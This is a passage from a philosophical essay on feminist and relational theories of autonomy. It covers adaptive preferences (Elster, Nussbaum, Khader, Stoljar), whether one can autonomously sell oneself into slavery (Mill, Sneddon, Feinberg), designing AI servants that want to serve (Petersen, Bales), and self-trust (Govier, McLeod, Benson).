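However, Sperry's six ways of relating a choice to deformed desires raise a problem that better evidence would not remove. If two women choose the same thing and only one of them is autonomous, what they choose cannot explain the difference. This counts against conditions that depend only on what is chosen, such as Babbitt's and the rule against giving up autonomy. It counts much less against conditions that depend on the beliefs behind the choice, because the two women's beliefs may differ.

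A procedural theorist can judge whether Helen is autonomous from how she thinks. Strong theorists such as Stoljar, Superson and Charles must also show that the norm she follows is false or oppressive. This is easy enough if the norm is that women matter less than men. It is harder with the women of a Sufi community in India whom Uma Narayan describes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these women live in relative seclusion at home and are expected to veil in public. They acknowledge that this severely limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men, but they also value it as a sign of modesty and of their superior standing among Muslim women. An outsider who calls the practice oppressive may well be right, but the women already know most of what she could tell them about its harms. Narayan warns against seeing such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy".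 Meyers thinks we would need far more consensus than we have before concluding that women who comply with genital cutting never do so autonomously.

Outsiders can also overlook autonomy if they apply the wrong standard. In her dissertation, Charles describes an example Paul Benson takes from Angela Davis, about enslaved women who cared for their families. Slaveholders saw only what they expected women to do. But the law treated these women and their children as property, and by raising families they were helping an oppressed people to survive, which Benson counts as resistance. He uses the example to support a theory that judges agency by outside norms, so he would not agree that such norms are useless. Still, an observer could choose the right norms only by finding out what the work meant to the women and to the people around them, and Sperry accuses Stoljar and Superson of neglecting that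 kind of inquiry.

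## Are preferences adapted to injustice failures of autonomy?

People often stop wanting what they cannot have, and philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. A girl whose parents would never send her to university may come to prefer cooking and cleaning with her mother. Many feminists doubt that this preference is really hers, though they don't object to anyone liking to cook. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) argues that in such cases the fault must lie in the history of the preference, because the preference is genuine and its content is not troubling in itself. But outside influence alone can't be the fault, since it shapes everyone's preferences.

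### The fox and the grapes

The standard example is a fable that the social theorist Jon Elster discusses in *Sour Grapes* (1983). A fox wants some grapes, finds he can't reach them, and decides they are sour. Elster used the fable against the kind of utilitarianism that measures people's welfare by how far they get what they want. By that measure, the fox has lost nothing once he stops wanting the grapes.

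Elster thinks that when the fox stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, his new preference is not autonomous because it arose "behind the back" of the fox. It is unpleasant to want what you can't get, and something like a drive removes the tension without any decision by the fox. Elster contrasts this with learning. A farm worker who reluctantly takes a factory job in the city, and after some years prefers city life, has learned what city life is like, and his preference is stable. The fox would probably want the grapes again if somebody lowered the branch. Adaptation also differs from character planning, in which a person knows that her options are limited and deliberately cultivates desires she can satisfy. Since the fox, the worker and the planner may all end up content with what they have, we can't tell from a preference alone whether adaptation produced it.

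Natalie Stoljar returned to this subject in "Autonomy and Adaptive Preference Formation", her chapter in Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). She reports a counterexample from the philosopher Donald Bruckner. After a period of mourning, a widow gradually stops wanting to share experiences with her husband and starts wanting to share them with someone new. She did not choose this change, which happened because her first preference had become impossible to satisfy, but nobody would say that her new love isn't her own.

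Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster never explains why. Being unconscious can't be what makes the process a problem, since hardly anyone decides to become hungry or sleepy. Elster also suggests that drives shape the fox's preference, whereas the planner's higher-order preferences (preferences about her own preferences) shape hers. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who wants all her desires to be obedient, and so unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. A higher-order preference has shaped her desires, but she has not planned anything.

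Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences have covert explanations, of which the person is necessarily unaware. The fox can keep thinking the grapes are sour only if he doesn't realise that he thinks so because they are out of reach. A hungry man, by contrast, can learn what causes his hunger and still want to eat. Colburn argues that if a preference depends on a person's ignorance of where it came from, she has not decided on it for herself. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), he adds that satisfying a preference makes our lives go better only if it has no covert explanation, which would explain why the fox is not as well off as he feels.

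Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. Bruckner's own test is whether the person rejects the preference, or would reject it if she examined it, regardless of how it arose. The widow is not a problem for Colburn, because she could know exactly why her feelings changed and still have them. The two disagree about people who would endorse a preference on examination only because they could not see its cause.

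### Vasanti

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen apply the idea more broadly, to people who have become used to severe deprivation over a lifetime. Nussbaum's best-known example is Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who stayed with a husband who abused her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the case, Vasanti thought the beatings were painful and bad, but regarded them as "a part of women's lot in life" that came with depending on a man and having left her own family for his.

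Vasanti differs from the fox because she doesn't tell herself that what she lacks is worthless. She may never have had hopes of a better marriage to give up. She can also say why she puts up with the abuse, so her attitude need not have a hidden explanation, though it may have one if hoping for anything better would be unbearable. But Nussbaum's concern about her does not depend on finding one.

Nussbaum blames Vasanti's lack of options and judges that lack by a moral standard. Elster had proposed a simpler test, on which necessity cannot have shaped a person's desire to do something if she is free to do it or not. Nussbaum points out that a short man who gives up on professional basketball and a woman with a weak voice who stops dreaming of the opera both fail this test. Both have adjusted sensibly, but Vasanti has adjusted to the absence of something that people have a right to. Nussbaum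 concludes that we need a theory of justice as well as a theory of the mind to distinguish her case from theirs.

Ann Cudd's *Analyzing Oppression* (2006) argues that oppression gives people "deformed desires", so that they come to want what oppresses them and turn away from goods they would otherwise want. Unlike Anita Superson, Cudd objects to how these desires are formed rather than to their content. She thinks oppressed people prefer social roles that tend to subordinate them, though they do not prefer subordination to equality. They prefer these roles because of coercive processes, among which she includes indoctrination, manipulation and adaptation to unfair circumstances.

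In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) makes a similar claim about a narrower class of preferences, arguing that adaptive preferences are less than fully autonomous if injustice causally shaped them. He distinguishes sovereignty (having the last word about a matter) from nonalienation (living by one's own deep commitments). The distinction helps explain why a woman's consent to stay in her marriage can seem both decisive and suspect. She may have the last word about whether to stay even if injustice has shaped the commitments behind her decision.

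Enoch's view has an odd consequence. Suppose a flood destroys the only school in one village, and the council in another closes the school to girls. A girl in each village gradually loses her wish to study, by the same psychological process. On Enoch's view, only the second girl's preference lacks autonomy because of injustice. One could defend this difference by saying that autonomy is opposed to rule by others, and that other people's wrongdoing has shaped the second girl's will. But the council may have excluded girls only to save money, with no interest in what she wanted.

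John Christman argues in Veltman and Piper's collection that it is not crucial whether a constraint comes from injustice or an accident. He imagines two women, Abby and Bernice, who are disabled in accidents. Abby changes what she values, while Bernice refuses to and lives with bitterness and regret. Christman judges that Abby has kept or regained her autonomy and that Bernice has lost much of hers, because she can no longer affirm the identity from which she acts. He compares them with Irina, who is forced into sex work, never accepts it, and thinks of herself as a survivor. He considers her at least minimally autonomous. If he is right about Abby, adapting to a loss can restore autonomy, but his comparison does not show that every contented adaptation does so.

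### Stoljar's two routes to the same verdict

Stoljar accepts that adaptive preferences are not non-autonomous by definition, but argues that many of the ones that concern feminists are non-autonomous. One of her arguments is about how these preferences form. Some women in South Asia go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat, and an elderly Javanese woman recalled being told as a child that women must discipline themselves because they are superior to men, who can't. Stoljar thinks that a woman taught like this may lack the procedural independence that Gerald Dworkin requires, or the exposure to alternatives that Christman requires, even if she has reflected on the belief and embraced it. Stoljar adds that nobody can say which teaching is coercive, or how much exposure is enough, without making moral judgments, so procedural theorists who explain the cases this way are no longer neutral.

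Stoljar's other argument relies on Joseph Raz's account of autonomy. Raz imagines a woman on a desert island who is hunted day and night by a wild beast. She makes many choices, but all are about how to avoid being eaten. He concludes that autonomy requires an adequate range of morally acceptable options. Vasanti lacks such a range, so Stoljar counts her decision to stay as non-autonomous. This argument does not depend on the content of the preference, and Stoljar now says that explaining the feminist intuition need not require a strong account.

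The argument from options does not show that adaptation itself makes a person less autonomous. Suppose that Vasanti's neighbour also has a violent husband and nowhere to go, but hates her situation and has never accepted it. Her options are exactly as bad as Vasanti's, so Raz's test gives the same result for both women. If Vasanti's acceptance makes her less autonomous than her neighbour, something about how she came to accept her situation must be responsible, as the argument about process claims. If it does not, the problem is her lack of options, and her adaptation is only a result of it.

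Cudd describes a case in which nobody adapts unconsciously. Where women earn less than men, a couple may calculate that the family will have more money if the mother stays at home. The father then gains experience and seniority, while the mother becomes an expert in unpaid work. When many couples do this, employers and everyone else come to expect it, and women's prospects at work get worse. Stoljar thinks that these mothers have less autonomy than members of groups that are not oppressed, because they have fewer adequate options. This is reasonable if autonomy comes in degrees. But a mother with a university degree and a choice of part-time jobs has far better options than the woman on Raz's island, and she may have enough options to be autonomous even if she has fewer than a man.

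### Khader's alternative

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) defines adaptive preferences without mentioning autonomy. On this definition, a person's preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with her basic flourishing, if she formed it under conditions that do not support such flourishing, and if she would not have formed it under better ones. Khader wants a conception of flourishing that is minimal and vague enough for people of different cultures to accept. An aid worker could then say that it is bad for the Javanese woman to go hungry, and that her circumstances led her to want to, without judging how well she reasons or whether the decision was hers.

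Under the last condition, a woman who would fast for religious reasons in any society does not have an adaptive preference, even if the fasting harms her, but a woman who fasts because her family praises wives who eat last probably does. Khader accepts that adaptive preferences sometimes reveal compromised autonomy but denies that they necessarily do. She also worries about what governments might do to people they classify as non-autonomous.

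Khader and Stoljar disagree about whether adaptive preferences and nonautonomous preferences are the same. Khader argues that on Raz's theory someone who chooses bullfighting would not be autonomous, because the sport is so dangerous, though few people would call the choice adaptive. Stoljar replies that Raz requires only that good options be available, so a person who has them can autonomously pick a bad one. She adds that anyone without the means for even minimal flourishing will also lack adequate options, so the preferences on Khader's list will fail Raz's test anyway. That seems correct, but it does not show that autonomy best explains what is wrong in these cases. Khader can say that deprivation both harms a person and limits her choices, and that the harm is enough to justify helping her.

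Rosa Terlazzo (2016) offers a compromise, an "indirectly substantive" account that keeps the link between adaptive preferences and autonomy but places the substantive requirement on the options a person has, not on which one she prefers. The Javanese woman may then have too little autonomy because she had no real chance to live differently, and nobody has to tell her that her values are wrong. The account shares a difficulty with Stoljar's use of Raz, since a woman who rejects her limited options has just as few as one who embraces them.

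### Bargaining under constraint

The Pirzadi, a community of Sufi women in India discussed by Uma Narayan, know the disadvantages of veiling and seclusion. Khader adds that they partly depend on income from a shrine, which attracts visitors because the women are visibly pure. Narayan describes their choice as "bargaining with patriarchy", since their society doesn't let them give up the veil and keep the income and standing that come with it. A woman who accepts these terms may value modesty, dislike being kept indoors, and be fully aware of both attitudes. Elster's fox, which decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour, is a poor model for her, because she hasn't convinced herself that what she can't have is undesirable.

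Harriet Baber interprets Vasanti in the same way. Vasanti could stay and have shelter but suffer abuse, or leave and escape the abuse but have nowhere to live. She could rationally choose to stay without wanting to be beaten, and Baber thinks Vasanti would have gladly chosen a home without violence. On this reading, she has an ordinary preference for safety that she cannot fully satisfy, rather than an adaptive preference.

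Stoljar answers that weighing costs and benefits well is not the same as governing oneself. The hounded woman's careful planning shows that this is true, but it also changes the reason for doubting Vasanti's autonomy. If Vasanti is making the best of a bad situation, her circumstances limit her, and her mind may be working perfectly well. Stoljar also argues that anyone who deceives herself about what she really wants, as Baber's fox does, lacks a skill that autonomy requires. This is a fair point about the fox, but it applies to Vasanti only if she was deceiving herself. She does not seem to have been, since she calls her abuse painful and bad.

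Friedman's example of a woman who stays in an abusive relationship differs from both. On Friedman's procedural account, the woman may be autonomous if she has reflected, rejected the alternatives and endorsed staying. Suppose she believes her marriage vows bind her and would stay even if a friend offered her a safe house and an income. She is not staying in exchange for shelter, so a lack of options can't explain her choice. Whether she governs herself depends on what one thinks of the commitment and how she acquired it. Cudd's questions about indoctrination seem more relevant here than Baber's about trade-offs.

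Improving people's options and seeing what they choose does not reliably separate bargains from real commitments. In a case Baber discusses, a journalist bought the freedom of Srey Mom, a Cambodian woman in a brothel, who went home to her village but later returned to prostitution. Baber concludes that her preference was genuine. But her other options were still poor after her release, so her return may have been another bargain. And as Stoljar points out, a preference that survives better conditions might still come from coercive teaching.

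Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, describes women who are neither resigned nor bargaining. One student at an American university, who did not lack opportunities, performed in abusive pornography and told interviewers that it made her feel strong, independent and in control. In Martin's view, the student valued the right thing, but the meanings her culture attached to power and sexual freedom led her to pursue it in a way that reinforced women's subordination. If Martin is right, we will miss some of oppression's effects on people if we look only for desires they have given up.

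Little evidence exists about how people outside philosophy judge such choices. Chakrabarty, Feiertag, McCallion and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Preferences*, surveyed lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often attributed adaptive attitudes to her and tended to regard them as rational, free and reflective of her identity. Gender and political orientation affected the answers, but changing the cultural setting of the story did not. These judgments are closer to Friedman's view than to Cudd's. They are weak evidence about autonomy, however, because a respondent may call a choice free and mean only that nobody forced it. Respondents also showed some tendency to blame the woman, and people who want to blame a victim have a motive to think she chose freely.

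## Can a person autonomously choose to become a slave?

Helen can stop obeying Mark whenever she likes, but a slave's owner may use force to keep him. If any choice is too servile to be autonomous, it should be the choice to sell oneself into slavery. Suppose Tomas, a healthy man of forty, sells himself for life to a neighbour called Reed and gives the money to his daughter. He has thought about it for a year and has paid a lawyer to explain every clause of the contract.

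People who find this sale appalling are likely to believe that Tomas cannot have chosen it autonomously, that his life as a slave will not be autonomous, and that nobody should enforce the contract. These are separate claims. In *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, Sneddon (2001) argues that a person could autonomously choose to sell himself, but that he would lose control of his life by doing so and that the state should forbid the sale. Robert Nozick, by contrast, holds in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. He can hold this and still agree that slaves do not govern their own lives.

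One can also doubt that the choice to become a slave was autonomous without doubting that the life that follows is. If Reed had hypnotised Tomas into signing, the choice would not have been Tomas's own. Yet Tomas might later reflect on his service and back it wholeheartedly, which is all that Frankfurt's test requires. Doubts about whether a choice was autonomous do not always cancel a contract. A shop can make Benson's student pay for her make-up even if an oppressive norm explains why she wanted it. Conversely, a judge might believe that Tomas chose freely, and even that he governs himself well under Reed, but still refuse to send the police after him if he runs away.

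### Mill on the slavery contract

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) opposes interfering with adults for their own good, yet Mill surprisingly approves of the law's refusal to recognise slavery contracts. *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism* (Pérez Salazar, 2021) introduces the case as one of Mill's limits on individual freedom, but Mill presents it as an exception to the rule that people should keep their agreements. He observes that the law sometimes releases a person from an agreement because it harms him, and that most civilised countries treat an agreement to become a slave as void.

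Mill argues that we leave people alone out of consideration for their liberty. A person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least bearable, and he usually does best if he pursues his good in his own way. But someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide. From then on, his staying is no evidence that he wants to stay. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". David Archard's article on the passage, *Freedom Not to be Free* (1990), takes its title from this phrase.

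On one reading, Mill's point is that liberty cannot be the reason for letting someone destroy his liberty. As Sneddon reports, Gerald Dworkin draws from the passage the general principle that we may interfere with a person for his own good only to preserve a wider range of freedom for him. Dworkin thinks this also supports laws requiring seat belts and motorcycle helmets, presumably because people who survive a crash have more choices ahead of them. Mill would hardly have welcomed the helmet law, since earlier in the same chapter he says that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and harm is possible but not certain, we should warn him and let him cross.

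Another reading emphasises permanence. Tomas's signature shows what he wanted on the day he signed. If he could leave, his staying would show that he still found the arrangement bearable, but the contract permanently removes that evidence. This reading fits Mill's next claim, that almost all agreements, except those about money, should leave people some liberty to withdraw. He also cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements for personal service should bind people only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by declaring the wish to do so.

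Some defenders of the ban argue instead that people who agree to slavery are probably not choosing voluntarily. Mill's text offers little support for this, because he describes the would-be slave as disposing of his life voluntarily. Joel Feinberg developed the argument in "Legal Paternalism" (1971). He argues that so few people would knowingly choose slavery that the state may presume that anyone who asks for it is confused, desperate or under pressure. Tomas could in principle prove otherwise, but reliable tests would be expensive and a mistake would ruin someone's life, so Feinberg thinks the state may reasonably refuse everyone. This is a good argument for a general rule, but it allows that Tomas may be one of the rare people who would choose slavery voluntarily.

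The permanence reading seems to fit the passage best, and it also helps Mill answer a familiar criticism. Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, slavery, and Mill's critique of paternalism*, describes critics who find Mill inconsistent because he wants the state to be neutral about how people should live but condemns non-autonomous lives, such as a servile wife's. If permanence is the problem, the state only has to recognise that once Tomas cannot leave, nobody can infer from his staying that the life suits him. It does not have to decide that serving Reed is a bad life for him.

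### Spending one's autonomy

The self-defeat argument does not depend on interpreting Mill correctly. It starts from the idea that we respect people's choices because autonomy is valuable. A choice to become a slave destroys the chooser's autonomy, so the value of autonomy cannot be a reason to respect that choice. Even if every step is correct, the conclusion is about how other people should treat Tomas's choice, not about whether the choice was autonomous. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg compares a person's authority over his own life to a nation's sovereignty. A nation can give up its sovereignty by signing a treaty of union, but it must be sovereign to sign one.

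We would need a strong substantive account to show that Tomas did not choose autonomously. A weak account would count his choice as non-autonomous only if he lacked the right attitude to himself, for example if he sold himself because he thought he was worth nothing. But he may have done it out of love for his daughter, knowing exactly what he would lose.

It is also doubtful that valuing autonomy justifies overruling Tomas. We should stop him if respecting autonomy means making sure that people have as much of it as possible. But it could instead mean letting people decide what matters most to them, and then Tomas may weigh his future autonomy against everything else he cares about. Friedman points out that a woman may value her marriage or her faith above her future autonomy, and Tomas may likewise value his daughter above his.

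The self-defeat argument also seems to prove too much. Sneddon discusses Richard Doerflinger, who uses the ban on selling oneself into slavery to argue against assisted suicide. Doerflinger reasons that death takes away even the little freedom that slavery leaves, so anyone who forbids voluntary slavery to protect freedom should also discourage assisted suicide. It is hard to accept the self-defeat argument and resist this extension. But doctors must respect a patient's refusal of a life-saving operation, even though her refusal also ends her freedom.

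Sneddon therefore looks for a different reason to ban the sale. He distinguishes shallow autonomy, which is acting on a desire that one wants to have, from deep autonomy, which is ruling one's life by reflecting on what is worth wanting and how to live. A man who wants coffee, and is content to want it, has shallow autonomy even if he has never asked whether coffee is worth wanting. A woman who lets her doctor decide her treatment gives up some choices, but she may have more control over her life if she gets well. Sneddon thinks that deep autonomy matters more, and that Tomas cannot use a shallowly autonomous choice to give up his right to it, because the right rests on a capacity for reflection that he shares with Reed and keeps after he signs. A state that let Reed own him would treat equals unequally.

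This explains why Reed still owes Tomas respect. But people can waive a right and keep the capacities it rests on. A patient who consents to surgery waives her right not to be cut, yet she remains just as rational. Stephen Kershnar's *A liberal argument for slavery* (2003) defends the view that people can waive the right not to be enslaved. The general presumption in favour of letting people make contracts then supports letting them sell themselves into slavery, though Kershnar grants that permitting this may not have good consequences. David Ellerman's *On the Renting of Persons* revives the opposing argument of democrats and abolitionists, who held that a contract to give up part of one's legal personhood was invalid "even with consent". Ellerman accepts that this argument also rules out the ordinary contract between employer and employee, so readers who find that contract acceptable will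 want a narrower principle.

A woman who lets her doctor decide for her can change her mind and take her decisions back. If Tomas signs a contract to become a slave but keeps his capacity to reflect, he plausibly also keeps a right to reconsider. That right is enough to make the contract unenforceable, without anyone having to show that he lacked autonomy when he signed it.

### When the person changes her mind

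A nun who regrets her vow may feel bound by it, and her church may disapprove if she leaves, but a modern liberal state will not force her to return, so she submits only as long as she is willing to. Mill would add that she should not leave without considering the people who rely on her, because someone who encourages others to rely on her acquires obligations to them. He thinks that these obligations should make little difference to her legal freedom to leave, but a great difference to whether she may leave in good conscience.

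States do enforce enlistment. Garnett imagines a woman who has always dreamt of serving her country, enlists in wartime, and cannot leave her post because the army shoots deserters. If she changes her mind after a month, she may be no freer to leave than Tomas is. But Humboldt's limit on time would allow her contract and exclude his, because her service will normally end.

Sometimes people bind a later self because they have good reason to distrust it. A woman with bipolar disorder might sign an advance directive while she is well, asking her doctors to admit her to hospital if she becomes manic, even if she refuses at the time. She cannot revoke it when she most wants to, but it seems to protect her self-government. A procedural account explains this well. Her refusal would come from an illness that disrupts her reflection, and once she recovers she can tear up the directive. Tomas's wish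 to leave Reed, by contrast, may be perfectly clear-headed, and the contract overrides it anyway. So the trouble with his contract is that it binds a later self who is competent to decide. (Directives about dementia are harder to judge, because the later self may never recover and may be content with a treatment that she once refused.)

Procedural theorists still have to decide when a person must meet their conditions. Walsh accepts that a person can choose submission autonomously if she meets them "at its inception and / or its continuation". The choice between "and" and "or" matters once Tomas regrets the sale, because he met the conditions when he signed but no longer endorses his service. If meeting them at the start is enough, his service is still autonomous while he is trying to escape, which is hard to believe. Requiring continued endorsement avoids that result but still counts the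 contented slave as autonomous, which Oshana denies because of the slave's social position.

### Is the chosen life less autonomous?

If Tomas never regrets the sale, his autonomy might still be incomplete. Garnett borrows Clare Chambers's distinction between first-order and second-order autonomy. The soldier lacks first-order autonomy because she has to follow orders, but she has second-order autonomy because she chose to live that way. Garnett explains his verdict on the Deferential Wife in the same way, and calls her "autonomously nonautonomous".

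Garnett argues that people need both kinds of autonomy to be full authors of their lives. He describes a young man who wants to be an architect but takes over the family farm because his father tells him to and he thinks sons should obey. He never decides that this was a mistake, though he often thinks about the life he gave up. Ben Colburn's theory, as Garnett reads it, would count him as autonomous mainly because he still endorses his decision. Garnett compares him to a novelist who chooses to write to somebody else's plot. She chose to use the plot, but she is less the author of the book than if she had thought of the plot herself.

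The comparison works only if the novelist takes whatever plot she is given. If she studies the outline and keeps it because she thinks it is good, she is hardly less its author. The young man is more like a novelist who would accept any outline, because he would also have obeyed his father about a different career. Practical deference therefore seems to make a life less autonomous, even when the person freely chose to defer. Garnett also allows that some deferential lives may be better overall than some independent ones, so a person can have good reason to accept the loss of autonomy.

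The distinction matters for consent because Garnett thinks that valid consent depends on first-order autonomy alone. Someone high on hallucinogenic drugs cannot consent to anything, even if he took the drugs freely. Garnett raises, but does not settle, the case of a deferential wife who asks a clinic for euthanasia mainly because her husband wants her to. She chose her marriage autonomously, but that would not show that her request is valid. By the same reasoning, Reed cannot treat the contract as Tomas's consent to everything Reed later does to him.

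### Designing beings that want to serve

Tomas had a life of his own before he sold himself into slavery, but some philosophers have asked about beings that would want to serve from the moment they existed, and so would have no earlier autonomy to give up. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends building robots with roughly human intelligence that want to do jobs people dislike, such as laundry. He agrees that it is wrong to enslave a person, whatever the person is made of. But he thinks that slaves have to work against their will, so a robot that loves doing laundry is not a slave. His defence covers only desires that a robot has from the start, because he considers it wrong to implant servile desires in someone who already exists.

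Petersen presents followers of Kant with a dilemma. If the robot can be autonomous, we respect it by letting it pursue its own ends, which include clean laundry. If it cannot be autonomous, we wrong it no more by having it do the laundry than we wrong a washing machine. The first half of this argument works only if autonomy depends on neither the content of the robot's ends nor their origin in a factory, which is true only on some procedural accounts. Petersen considers the objection that autonomy comes in degrees and that a life of laundry has less of it. He replies that the robot does not lose a better life, because it would otherwise not have existed, but he admits that this raises unsolved problems about when it is good to create additional lives.

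In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) imagines AI servants with moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake. They are about as intelligent as people, enjoy their work, and could leave at any time, but have no desires unrelated to serving. Bales argues that creating them would impair their autonomy, which is a strong reason not to do it, though other reasons could outweigh it. He assumes that autonomy depends partly on a being's history and its relations to others.

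Bales argues partly from the content of the AI's desires. The AI vacuums because a person wants a clean room and cooks because a person wants dinner, so all its desires derive from someone else's. Bales explicitly adopts a strong substantive view here, and observes that even the most servile human has some independent desires. He also argues that a being with only derivative desires lacks self-respect because it does not respond to its own value, an argument that requires a weak substantive account. Neither argument clearly applies to Petersen's laundry robot, which may like clean laundry for its own sake, as some people like gardening, and not care what anyone else wants.

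Bales's argument about history does apply to it. He starts with Alfred Mele's example of Ann, an industrious graduate student, and Beth, whom a dean hypnotises until she is just as industrious. Only Ann's devotion to work seems autonomous. For a newly created being, as Bales interprets Mele, the test is whether it can practically shed the desires its makers gave it. People cannot easily shed their desire for food either, but they have many other desires and acquire new ones. Bales's servants have only the desires their makers gave them, so they fail the test. They are free to leave, as the nun is, but that freedom does little for them because their makers have ensured that they will never want to.

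Petersen's robot might do better. He accepts that it could reason its way out of its love of laundry, though with difficulty, as priests renounce sex, and that forcing it to keep doing laundry would then be slavery. Bales accepts that ensuring an AI serves people to some extent need not impair its autonomy. So on a procedural account that considers history, they may agree about a robot that has varied interests and can revise them.

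Bales prefers a relational version of the argument, on which influencing someone's desires is illegitimate if it shows a lack of respect for her agency. Makers who shape an AI's desires to serve their own are treating it as a tool. But if an identical AI came to want the same things by accident, nobody would have disrespected it, so this argument would not count against its autonomy. Bales's arguments about content and self-respect still would. The makers of the first AI may have behaved worse, but it is not clear why that should make it less autonomous than the second. Enoch's view of preferences shaped by injustice faces the same difficulty.

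Bales also argues that creating a servant may wrong it even if it would otherwise not exist. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table, because he thinks she should eat something healthier, may wrong her without making her worse off. Bales discusses Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Kavka and Bales think this is wrong even if life as a slave is better for the child than never existing. That seems right, but an ordinary child would probably grow up hating slavery, so the example is weaker evidence about beings that enjoy serving.

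## Does autonomy require self-trust and a sense of one's own worth?

Weak substantive accounts give no reason to deny that Tomas's choice is autonomous if he never doubted his own worth. They apply better to someone who reasons well and wants nothing servile, but trusts her own judgment so little that she hardly uses it, or feels unfit to decide anything.

Self-trust, self-worth and self-esteem are easy to confuse. A cellist who has just failed an audition may have low self-esteem for a week, meaning that she thinks poorly of her own qualities and achievements. She may still have self-trust, because she relies on herself to hear what went wrong and to practise honestly. Self-worth, in the sense relevant here, is her sense that she counts as much as other people and that her conduct is hers to decide and explain. It does not depend on how well she plays, so another cellist might know that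 she plays superbly and still think it is not her place to decide whether she goes on tour.

### Relying on one's own conclusions

Trudy Govier argues in *Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem* (1993) that autonomy requires self-trust. Suppose a woman thinks carefully about leaving her job and decides that she should, but then ignores her conclusion because it is only hers. Something other than her own reflection will then determine what she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Govier thinks that people can rely on their own judgment only if they have a sense of their "own basic competence and worth" and can keep it when others criticise them.

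Govier's evidence comes from women who had survived rape or incest. They tended to blame themselves, value themselves less, and doubt their competence and judgment. This is good evidence that other people can destroy someone's self-trust, but weaker evidence that she loses her autonomy as well, because a woman who doubts herself may still decide to testify and do so. An assault can also leave a person frightened or depressed, which could interfere with her decisions even if she trusted herself.

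Self-trust may also be only a cause of autonomy rather than part of it. Suppose a man distrusts his judgment about houses, but the seller gives him until Friday, so he buys the one he thinks is best. He seems to have decided for himself, although he felt no confidence. If so, acting on one's own conclusions is part of autonomy, and a good opinion of one's judgment is only the usual cause of acting on them. Govier describes self-trust as both a positive sense of one's motives and competence and a willingness to depend on oneself. Her argument about idle reflection supports requiring this willingness better than it supports requiring the positive sense.

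### McLeod's justified self-trust

Carolyn McLeod developed her account from women's experiences of reproductive medicine. Her 1999 dissertation, *Self-Trust and Reproductive Autonomy*, which has the same title as her 2002 book, defines self-trust as optimism about one's own competence and moral integrity in some area of life. The inclusion of integrity distinguishes self-trust from self-confidence. In one of her examples, a woman named Sheila had assumed that her pregnancy would go smoothly, which McLeod calls self-confidence. Sheila had also trusted herself to act responsibly, and had gone hiking at a slower pace and with a lighter pack than usual. After miscarrying at eleven weeks, she blamed the hike, though it was very unlikely to have been the cause, and decided that she had been selfish. McLeod counts this as a loss of self-trust.

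Anna had a positive pregnancy test at six weeks and began to miscarry the next day. Her partner was loving and concerned, but she found it hard to express what she felt, and wondered whether she should be so upset when she had not "lost a baby". McLeod connects this confusion with how people respond to miscarriage, often calling it a blessing in disguise or treating it as no reason for deep grief. A woman who hears this may begin to doubt that she understands her own emotions, and so find it harder to use them to decide what to do.

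McLeod requires self-trust to be justified, which rules out underestimating one's competence as well as overestimating it. This requirement is hard to apply to Janet, who had charted her cycle and knew that she was pregnant. When she started bleeding, her doctor questioned whether she had ever been pregnant, and she wondered if she had imagined it. An ultrasound later proved her right. Her self-distrust was mistaken, but two negative tests and a doctor's opinion gave her some reason for it, even though early tests can be unreliable. McLeod thinks Janet gave way partly because of a norm of ranking technical evidence above what a woman knows from her own body. If so, how far she should have trusted herself depends on how much weight such evidence deserves.

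McLeod's view is weakly substantive because it requires a person to affirm her own moral worth. Govier's is harder to classify. The Stanford entry cites her beside McLeod as a weak substantive theorist, but later describes her notion of self-trust as apparently compatible with value-neutral accounts. The classification depends on what she means by "worth". A procedural theorist can accept that autonomy requires people to consider their own reasoning worth listening to, but an account that also requires them to believe they matter morally is not value-neutral.

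Cases of excessive self-trust are a problem for McLeod's requirement that self-trust be justified. *Self‐Trust, Social Roles, and Autonomy* argues that too much self-trust can undermine autonomy just as too little can, and Tanesini classes arrogance as a pathological form of trust in one's own intellect. But an amateur investor who overrates his skill and loses his savings still seems to have made his own decision. His unjustified confidence led him to rely on his own judgment, whereas Anna's self-doubt made it harder for her to rely on hers.

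### The physician's wife

Paul Benson's "Free Agency and Self-Worth" (1994) begins with the 1944 film *Gaslight*. A man who wants the jewels hidden in his wife's house sets out to convince her that she is losing her mind. He takes a brooch from her purse so that she doubts her memory of putting it there, and he keeps her away from friends who might reassure her. She becomes confused and stops trusting herself.

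A procedural theorist can explain why the wife in the film is not autonomous. If she learned how her husband had produced her doubts, she would be horrified, so she fails Christman's historical test. Benson therefore changes the story to one about an excitable and imaginative woman in the late nineteenth century who is prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a respected physician, sincerely concludes that she is hysterical, as other doctors of the time would. She trusts him and accepts the diagnosis. She comes to feel helpless and disoriented, loses her sense of worth, and avoids company.

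This woman seems to pass the procedural tests. She wants to stay at home and approves of wanting to, since she thinks she is unstable. She also knows how she came to think so. A doctor she trusts told her, for reasons that the science of her day accepted. So she did not resist the process and would not have resisted if she had paid more attention to it. Her ability to reason is intact, and nobody has threatened or deceived her.

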